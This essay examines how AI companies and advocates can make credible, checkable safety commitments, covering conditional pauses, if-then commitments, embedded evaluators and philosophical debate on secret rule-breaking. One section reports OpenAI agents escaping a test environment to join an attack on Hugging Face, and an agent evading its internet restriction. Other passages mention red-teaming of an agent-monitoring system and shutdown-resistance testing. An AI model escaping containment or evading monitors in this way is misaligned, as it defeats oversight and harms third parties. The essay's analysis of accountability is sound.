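Critics often call it hypocritical to warn that AI could kill everyone while building it. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites mainly for false signalling, which means suggesting by what you say that you behave better than you do. Someone who condemns a practice seems to be saying that they don't engage in it.

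Their five studies support this explanation. Participants took condemnation of an act as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and found it more convincing than a direct statement such as "I don't do that". They judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Hypocrites who confessed to an unrelated misdeed got no such benefit.

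An AI company that says "this could kill everyone, and we are building it" resembles an honest hypocrite in that it openly admits to doing what it warns against. But few people think Anthropic isn't building AI. The company gives the impression that it is more careful than its rivals and will put safety before profit. If it sometimes cuts corners, admitting that AI is dangerous doesn't correct that impression. The relevant admission would be "we released this model before finishing the tests we had planned", or "we have probably made our competitors go faster".

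A speaker can also lose the benefit of an admission by being more candid in private than in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers word their fears to sound sensible in the press but express fear to colleagues. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and said that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Marks came much closer to what Jordan and colleagues call honest, as did Hubinger with his estimate.

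An honest hypocrite also admits to doing wrong, whereas a lab leader normally claims to be doing right. "I know I shouldn't, but I do" disarms people partly because it makes no excuse. "I know it might kill you, but it's for the best" is a calculation about harm to other people, so it may attract the trust penalty even if nobody thinks it hypocritical. The lapses in these studies were also minor compared with endangering humanity, and an audience may reasonably decide that someone who admits to that should stop. A candid leader avoids deceiving people but still has to defend the conduct, which is harder.

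### Turning the argument into an offer

If a company builds dangerous AI only because others would, it should be willing to slow down when the others do. A speaker can make that explicit by replacing "we can't stop, because they won't" with "we will slow down if they do, and this is how everyone could check". Anthropic came close in June, when it said, as quoted in Lawfare, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading companies verifiably did the same. But "expect" makes this a forecast rather than a promise, and it is unclear which companies would have to join.

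More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, then signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The Decoder points out that the letter asks only for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree with one another. The limited request helps explain why so many could sign, and it also means that no company broke a promise by carrying on as before.

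Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard explanation of why AI labs struggle to slow down. Suppose that two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together.

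A company that will slow down only if its rival does is protected from getting 1, provided that it can tell what the rival is doing. Suppose that the rival secretly races on, and let d be the chance that someone catches it, after which both companies race and get 2. The cheat can then expect

2d + 4(1 − d),

which is less than 3 if d is above one half. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be above 90%. Companies that expect superintelligence to bring the winner enormous wealth or power therefore need very good verification before they can rely on each other's promises.

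Amodei's September plan addresses this first. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, depend on others. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. A week earlier, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers had called on the companies to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

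In November Amodei added figures. He wants a law that would stop companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, from using it to improve future ones. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days, as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives median estimates of what such waits would achieve and stresses that they are very uncertain.

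| Waiting period, if kept for every new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial in such a close race. Both could be right, because the delay may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors, which is evidence that it means what it says, and still give the public very little extra time. A company announcing a slowdown should state both the length of the delay and how long it is expected to put off dangerous capabilities.

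The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that Anthropic can't control, so the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also objects to making the longer wait depend on rivals, since he believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. Anthropic gives the usual answer, quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. That may be a good reason not to stop for years, but it is a poor reason to choose 14 days over 30, given that Anthropic has just delayed a model by six weeks on its own.

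Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to deal with China. Amodei thinks pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, compares what Anthropic proposed in June to an extremely complex form of arms control.

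OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they call this a commitment every leading company should be willing to make. But as Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they do, it is hard to name anything OpenAI could do that would clearly break the commitment.

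They do suggest a measure, perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had put it forward a week earlier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 does as well, on average, as someone choosing at random among eight possible next words. Evaluators could measure it cheaply on text that the companies had not seen. But OpenAI also thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

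The weakness of all these offers is that the company gives up nothing until somebody accepts. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype in June, because it had called for a coordinated pause a week after confidentially filing to go public. A company can answer that suspicion by pausing first for a limited time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes how one company could stop its research on making models more capable, using its own definition of what that covers, and move the staff to safety work and products. If the others don't follow, it starts again. He presents this as an answer to Scott Alexander, who had argued against urging companies to stop unilaterally. Irving also warns that a conditional promise is harder to carry out than it sounds, because a company has to decide from ambiguous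 evidence whether its rivals have really responded, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

The offer should therefore specify what will count as a response. A lab leader who wanted to make one might say:

> We earn money from building AI, and we have probably made the race faster. We stay in it because we think our rivals are only months behind us and would take less care, though we can't prove that. On 1 March we will stop all research on making our models more capable, for 90 days. Outside evaluators who can see everything running on our computers will publish a report every two weeks on whether we have stopped. If our two largest American competitors have done the same by 30 May, and given evaluators the same access, we will stay stopped for as long as they do, up to a year. If they haven't, we will start again and publish what they told us.

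The dates, the wording and the choice of two competitors are invented. A critic could object that Chinese companies would catch up during the year, or that 90 days is too short for rivals to respond. The speaker would have to answer both objections, but the company's offer would be clear, and by the middle of March anyone could check in the evaluators' first report whether the company had done what it promised.

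## Making a public commitment that others can check

AI companies publish many statements about safety that sound like promises but would be very hard to break. OpenAI has written that it "will advocate for compatible international approaches" to managing AI risk. This is a goal that the company could meet by holding a few meetings with diplomats, even if the diplomats never agreed on anything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making." This is a statement of values, which describes what the company cares about but not what it will do. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if its rivals did. That was only a forecast, which could turn out wrong without the company breaking its word.

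Amodei's September promise to let outside evaluators into Anthropic was a commitment, because if no evaluators had arrived, his supporters and critics would both have had to say he broke it. A useful test is whether a supporter and a critic could agree in advance on what would break the promise. The word "will" isn't enough, since it appears in goals too.

When speakers can't control an outcome, the honest choice is to state a goal rather than promise a result. An advocate can't promise a treaty, for example, and a researcher can't promise to solve alignment. Stating a goal misleads people when the speaker could have promised something definite but chose words that only sound like a promise.

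### The parts of a commitment

A company might commit to this rule: "We will not train a stronger model until outside testers confirm that we can shut this one down." But almost every phrase contains a loophole the company could use if it wanted to escape the commitment. The wording in the last column is invented.

| Part | What the sentence leaves open | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
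| Who it binds | Whether "we" includes subsidiaries and partners | The company, its subsidiaries and anyone who trains models on its computers |
| Trigger | What makes a model "stronger" | Any training run that would use more computing power than the current model's |
| Required act | What the testers have to confirm | Before the run starts, testers shut the current model down in all of 100 agreed situations |
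| Who decides that the trigger was met | Presumably the company | The company, but if the testers disagree, the run waits |
| Who checks | Which testers, and what they can see | Two named organisations that can see a record of every training run and publish without approval |
| Exit clause | When the promise ends | After two years, or after 90 days' public notice with reasons |
| Cost of breach | What happens if the company breaks it | The company loses $100 million that it has already placed with a trustee |

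Precise wording makes a promise easier to check but can also make it easier to get around. A trigger based on computing power would miss a model that improved because of better training methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A company could address this by adding a second trigger based on test scores.

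### If-then commitments

The leading AI companies have written many of their safety promises as if-then commitments. In the basic form, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

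In Karnofsky's example, the commitment applies once a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a dangerous pathogen. He calls this condition a tripwire. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model.

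People who disagree about the danger can support the same promise. Those who think AI will soon be able to help build such weapons expect the commitment to produce important safeguards, while those who think this will never happen expect the developer to do little more than run some tests.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, researchers would ask determined novices to make and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and count how many succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, and versions with a harmless substitute are slow and expensive. Most tests at the time of Karnofsky's paper were therefore much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that does well might still be little help in a laboratory.

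Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, which makes the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, even without proof that it has reached it. This will cause some false alarms, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss every alarm as false.

Companies and outside reviewers can disagree about such warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both sides can be honest because the evidence is ambiguous. A commitment should therefore say what happens while they disagree, since stopping the work may set the company back needlessly and continuing it leaves the public exposed to the risk.

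The "then" half needs to be written as carefully as the "if" half, because an outsider can hardly show that a company broke a promise to do whatever it thought appropriate. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had already matched specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework let the company choose suitable safeguards case by case, though the company intended to be more specific later.

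### Why checking matters more than solemn wording

A company can make its promises more believable by accepting a penalty in advance for breaking them, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Corporations, for example, have a legal right to be sued. Without it, a company would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no reason to believe that it would repay them.

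Here is an invented example. A safety pledge brings a company 5 units of trust, and being caught breaking it costs 8. If q is the chance of being caught, a company that makes the pledge and plans to cheat can expect to gain

5 − 8q,

which is positive whenever q is below 5/8, or 62.5%. If the chance is only 20%, the cheat gains 3.4 units on average.

Suppose the chief executive makes the same pledge in a solemn speech to the United Nations, and this doubles both the trust it brings and the loss from being caught. The cheat now expects to gain 10 − 16q, so cheating is still worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 62.5%. But at a 20% chance, the solemn speech raises the cheat's average gain from 3.4 to 6.8.

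At a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 25 units to deter cheating. More inspections might be easier to arrange than a penalty that large. If one inspection catches 40% of breaches, two independent inspections catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, which is just enough.

Suppose also that the promised safety tests would reduce one company's payoff by 2 units and another's by 6, perhaps because the second would miss an important launch. With a 40% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 1.8 to either company. The first does better by keeping its word, which is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The second would lose 1 unit by keeping its word, so it makes the pledge and cheats. The public hears the same pledge from both. Once the chance of being caught is above 62.5%, the second company does best to promise nothing, so the public can tell the two apart by whether they make the pledge.

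These sums assume that the company will still need people's trust when someone exposes it. The law can add a penalty that doesn't depend on trust. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and a European code of practice. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover. Breaking a published promise isn't always illegal, but when it is, the company risks a large fine as well as embarrassment.

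### When a costly signal predicts behaviour

People often take a sacrifice as proof of sincerity. Researchers at LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that runs experiments on religion and ritual, tested when that inference is sound in three studies with more than 2,200 participants, published in iScience. Participants could pay to signal their commitment to a group. The researchers then saw who cooperated in a public goods game, where players choose how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone.

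When participants had to decide quickly, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but did not consistently predict later behavior. When participants had more time, cooperative people were more likely to choose cheap signals, and those signals predicted later cooperation more reliably.

Companies usually think for a long time before they announce a safety measure, so their situation is closer to that of the unhurried participants. The comparison is loose, because the participants were individuals playing for small stakes. Still, the results are a reason not to judge how far to trust a company by how much its gesture cost. It also matters whether the gesture makes later cheating harder. A two-week pause may be very expensive and leave a company as free to cheat as before, whereas giving evaluators access to its records might cost little and make its next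 breach much easier to detect.

### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

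Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the body of the paper. The individual results support the lower figure. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three questions, for a maximum of 48 points in total. Three companies earned two points each, eleven earned none, and the remaining two must have earned one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or about 17%.

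The 17% figure doesn't show how well the companies protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it scored the same as a company with no security. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have a better excuse for silence on security than on any other subject. Wang and colleagues reply that, for each requirement, at least one company had publicly met it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

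The scoring method could also be generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. The eight that made images or sound averaged 84%. Every company also earned a point for reporting what its models could do, which it might have done anyway as advertising. The scores therefore don't show how much the pledges changed the companies' conduct.

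Vague wording, such as the companies' promise "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and protect children, made the scoring harder. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, then the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, and suggest that companies could report on their progress after six months.

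Nobody appears to have scored the White House pledges again. Stanford researchers run a broader index of how much AI companies disclose, but it doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, includes Anthropic's statement that its web crawler doesn't enter password-protected pages. Anthropic also publishes its own account of how its practices relate to its voluntary commitments, and cites a certificate under an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that someone outside the company examined its procedures, but it is little evidence that the company kept a promise about a particular model.

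### Pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's closed test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July and announced the pause on 18 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

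Despite the improvements, on 20 September another agent, which was not supposed to have internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses.

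Both pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give something up for safety after a public failure. For the September pause, it also said what it would do before resuming, which is more than many companies do. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. An outside check can find problems that a company has missed. METR describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

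Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving a model that is nearly ready to sell is more convincing than promising to do so one day. But OpenAI applied its own standards to its own tests. Outsiders would have learned more from the decision if OpenAI had published the pass mark beforehand, because they could then predict what it would do with the next model that failed.

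### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic kept its September promise about outside evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people had received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require the team to remove some sensitive information.

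Outside reviewers had previously accepted tighter restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement with Anthropic that let the company block the review entirely. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the newer terms worked at Anthropic.

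| Review | What the reviewers could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
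| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions anyway, along with a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly what is missing. If an assessor has to keep quiet about redactions, readers may think they have seen everything important.

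Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but outsiders would need such a check before they could rely on any promise to move resources into safety.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given. He also thinks METR is too close to the company, since some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

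METR's record partly rebuts the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR also took no payment for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Gyges's objection about authority is stronger. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern that a bank supervisor with legal powers doesn't have. The evaluators make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise and tell the public, but they can't force Anthropic to keep one.

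Even a powerful assessor needs definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification too early, because companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. For now, outsiders can probably verify a company's actions, such as stopping a training run, more easily than they can verify that its model is safe.

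### What advocates and researchers can promise

Advocates and independent researchers have no model to withhold, but they can make promises about their honesty and judgement, which they ask people to rely on.

Funding is a good subject for a first commitment, because listeners often suspect that warnings are motivated by money. METR has announced that it raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months. An organisation could go further and promise to name every large donor within a month of accepting the money. It should say what counts as large and whether the rule covers donors who work for AI companies or own shares in them. An outside accountant could check the list, since American charities' public tax returns usually omit donors' names.

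Researchers can also have personal conflicts of interest. During the assessment of Anthropic, one member of METR's team had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. A researcher could promise to follow the same procedure every time, and to announce any talks about a job with a company whose products they assess.

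Organisations can also commit to publishing their mistakes. METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents in *Update on Security at METR*, including the theft in March of a key that gave access to public AI models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, so it could probably have kept quiet. An organisation that promises corrections should say how soon and where they will appear. If an advocate makes a false claim in a video that a million people watch, a correction on an obscure web page doesn't do much good. Researchers can also make errors easier to find, as Wang and colleagues did when they released all 480 of their scores with reasons and sources.

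Conditions for changing one's mind are harder to write, because nobody can promise to believe something in future. A researcher can instead promise to publish a new estimate when a stated event happens. For example, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could write: "If outside testers spend six months trying to make the leading models resist shutdown, and fail, I will publish a new estimate within 30 days. If it is still 10%, I will explain why." Anyone can check whether the researcher keeps this if-then commitment, because it requires a public act. The researcher should also name a result that would raise the estimate, because otherwise the promise looks like a concession to one side.

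An advocacy group could combine several of these promises:

> We take no money from AI companies or from people who work for them. If a donor gives us more than $5,000, we will name them within 30 days, and an outside accountant will check our list of donors each January. We will correct any factual error within a week, in the place where it appeared. If the testers named on our website confirm that every leading developer can shut down its strongest model, we will stop calling for a halt to training and say what we want instead. We will give 60 days' notice, with reasons, before we change any of these rules.

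A critic could still ask whether a retired employee with millions of dollars in shares counts as someone who works for an AI company, and the group ought to settle that before it receives a cheque from such a person. But a group like this has an advantage over a company because its opponents will look for breaches without being asked or paid. By the reasoning of the signalling example, its promises can be fairly believable even though they are easy to make, if it publishes enough for those opponents to check.

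## Staying candid while speaking in rules

A promise can be specific and easy to check and still mislead people about how its maker thinks. Suppose a lab leader makes every decision by comparing expected values, but has read that people trust those who follow rules and so announces, "We never release a model that has failed an outside safety test." Listeners will assume that the company would hold back a failed model even if releasing it seemed likely to save lives or earn billions. If the leader would release it in that case, the leader has deceived them, even if the company has never released a failed model.

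### Three cases of rule-talk

Someone who decides by consequences can use the language of rules in three ways.

| Case | What the speaker does when the numbers favour breaking the rule | What the audience may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept rule | Keeps it | Why the speaker keeps it |
| Droppable rule | Breaks it | What the speaker will do later |
| Rule for show | Takes no notice of the rule, whatever the numbers favour | What the speaker is doing now |

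A company that binds itself to a rule because it expects better results that way can leave that reason out without deceiving anyone. It does deceive people if it gives a false reason, such as saying that gambling with lives is always wrong when its leaders don't believe that.

A rule that the speaker expects to follow only while the numbers support it is a forecast presented as a rule. If a company states a rule only for show, it is lying about its current practice, and people inside the company will usually know it.

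Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company would keep its rule when its calculations favor breaking it, because until that happens the company acts the same way in either case. Suppose the rule and the calculations disagree in one decision out of 20. A company that would drop its rule then has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of getting through ten decisions without breaking it. After ten decisions with no breach, an observer who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should be only about 63% confident that the company would keep its rule. One decision in which the company followed its rule even though its own published figures favored breaking it would be much better evidence.

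Speakers can also misjudge whether they will keep a rule. A leader who sincerely means to keep one may never have imagined a rival launching a better model the following week. It helps to ask beforehand what benefit would justify breaking the rule. If the leader can name one, it belongs among the stated exceptions.

### Whether a consequentialist may hide the reasons

Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts with an easy case. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, may think it right to lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. If lying is right for him, it is right for every voter, so he has only found a more complicated rule that he could announce openly.

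The harder cases are acts that do good only while they remain rare. An army marching across a bridge might break it, but a single traveller won't. Similarly, a utilitarian might do more good by breaking a useful rule once, as long as others keep following it. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world", and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

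He thought such cases very rare, because conscientious people could seldom be sure that their example would do no harm, and because concealment damages the speaker's habit of telling the truth. He also considered professions whose members privately relax a rule that everyone else keeps. He wrote that they usually do so for their own convenience, and that a utilitarian will mostly do better to get the ordinary rule enforced on them. A company that quietly exempts itself from its published safety rule looks a lot like one of these professions.

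In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), the philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, quotes their startling example of a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation and use the organs to save four others, without anyone suspecting her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the patient would be right in those circumstances, but only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, and they would not recommend it to anyone.

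Singer gives a milder example in an interview that Caplan reprints in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Campaigners might ask people to give 10% of their income to the poor, even though they believe people should give more, because asking for more would put off so many people that less would be raised overall. Singer would admit this to anyone who asked why the figure was 10%. This is much less deceptive than the surgeon's secret, but only people who think to ask would learn the reason.

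Caplan had already called it "all but certain" that Singer's moderate public statements about charity were a noble lie. The interview only partly supports him. Singer agreed that a 10% standard could be an example of secret morality, but said he hadn't endorsed it in recent years and had published a scale that rises to a third of income for high earners. But Singer has little chance of clearing himself completely, because someone who has defended useful deception can't prove that a given statement isn't an example of it. AI researchers who have written in favour of white lies for the greater good would have the same problem.

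Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism". As Singer explains the objection, Williams had in mind colonial officials who teach the local people simple rules but break them when they think it best. Singer replies that the officials' belief in their right to rule is objectionable, but that secret morality doesn't depend on that belief. The reply works for a stranger who tells a single lie out of kindness, but less well for an AI company, where a few people with private information make decisions for billions who did not choose them. The company's staff probably know more than the public about how their models behave, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much danger other people should accept.

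John Rawls required that everyone in a society be able to know its principles of justice and know that others accept them. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes this from two weaker demands. One rules out a moral theory only if it could ever require everybody to believe some other theory, and the other rules it out if it could require this of even one person. Eggleston rejects all three, arguing that even the most plausible version is too demanding and assumes what it needs to prove. He may be right about moral theories, since a theory could be true and still do harm when people believe it. A promise is different because its purpose is to let other people rely on it, and they can't sensibly do that if they misunderstand when it applies.

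In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare argued on consequentialist grounds that people should hold rules firmly, because those who recalculate under pressure would deceive themselves too often. He separated everyday moral thinking, which should follow simple principles that people feel bad about breaking, from the critical thinking that selects those principles. A lab leader could explain all of this reasoning to the public without weakening the rule. But Hare was still a utilitarian at the critical level, and Eggleston lists him among the writers who echo Sidgwick's conclusions about secrecy.

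Hooker's view leaves less room for secrecy. *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, considers the idea that moral rules must be suitable for people to teach, acknowledge openly and use to justify their conduct to others. His own theory includes that requirement. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that people should use rules to make decisions and as their public morality. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker argues that if nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to think that those rules also determine which acts are wrong. On that view, the surgeon would be doing wrong even if nobody ever found out.

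In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test. He compares the consequences of his options, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he includes the downside that the friend would never have told him.

Suppose a company would gain 10 by breaking a safety promise that had earned it trust worth 15. An ordinary calculation might ignore the 15 because the company already has that benefit. Christiano's test subtracts it, since nobody would have trusted the company if they had known it would break the promise. Breaking it is therefore worth 10 − 15 = −5. But if the company would gain 40, the result would be 40 − 15 = 25, and it would break the promise. Christiano accepts this. He treats keeping his word as a consideration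 to weigh and "not a hard-and-fast rule", and he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret. He can admit this without contradiction because he does so in public.

Under the test, a small chance of discovery also does not make cheating safe. If people have a 5% chance of noticing bad behaviour instead of 50%, Christiano expects them to draw a conclusion about ten times as strong when they do notice, so the expected loss of trust is about the same (0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1).

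In a later comment, he still broadly endorsed the post but had less conviction about the whole subject, and thought his attempts to justify every moral norm by its consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a post on the same forum, raises another doubt. We trust a person who abhors lying more than one who avoids it to protect a reputation, and we may similarly distrust someone who values integrity only for its results.

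None of these writers was discussing an AI company's promises, so the following table extends their views to a new case.

| View | May a company keep a rule but hide its real reason? | May it hide that it would drop the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Yes, if openness would do more harm | Yes, but very rarely |
| de Lazari-Radek and Singer | Yes, if secrecy has better results | Yes, if it can expect the secret to last |
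| Hare | Yes, in principle | In principle, but it should distrust its own judgement |
| Williams | No, if insiders think the public can't handle the reason | No |
| Rawls, applied to promises | No | No |
| Hooker | Only if it could defend the rule openly | No |
| Christiano | Only if it still would with everyone knowing that it does such things | Same answer |

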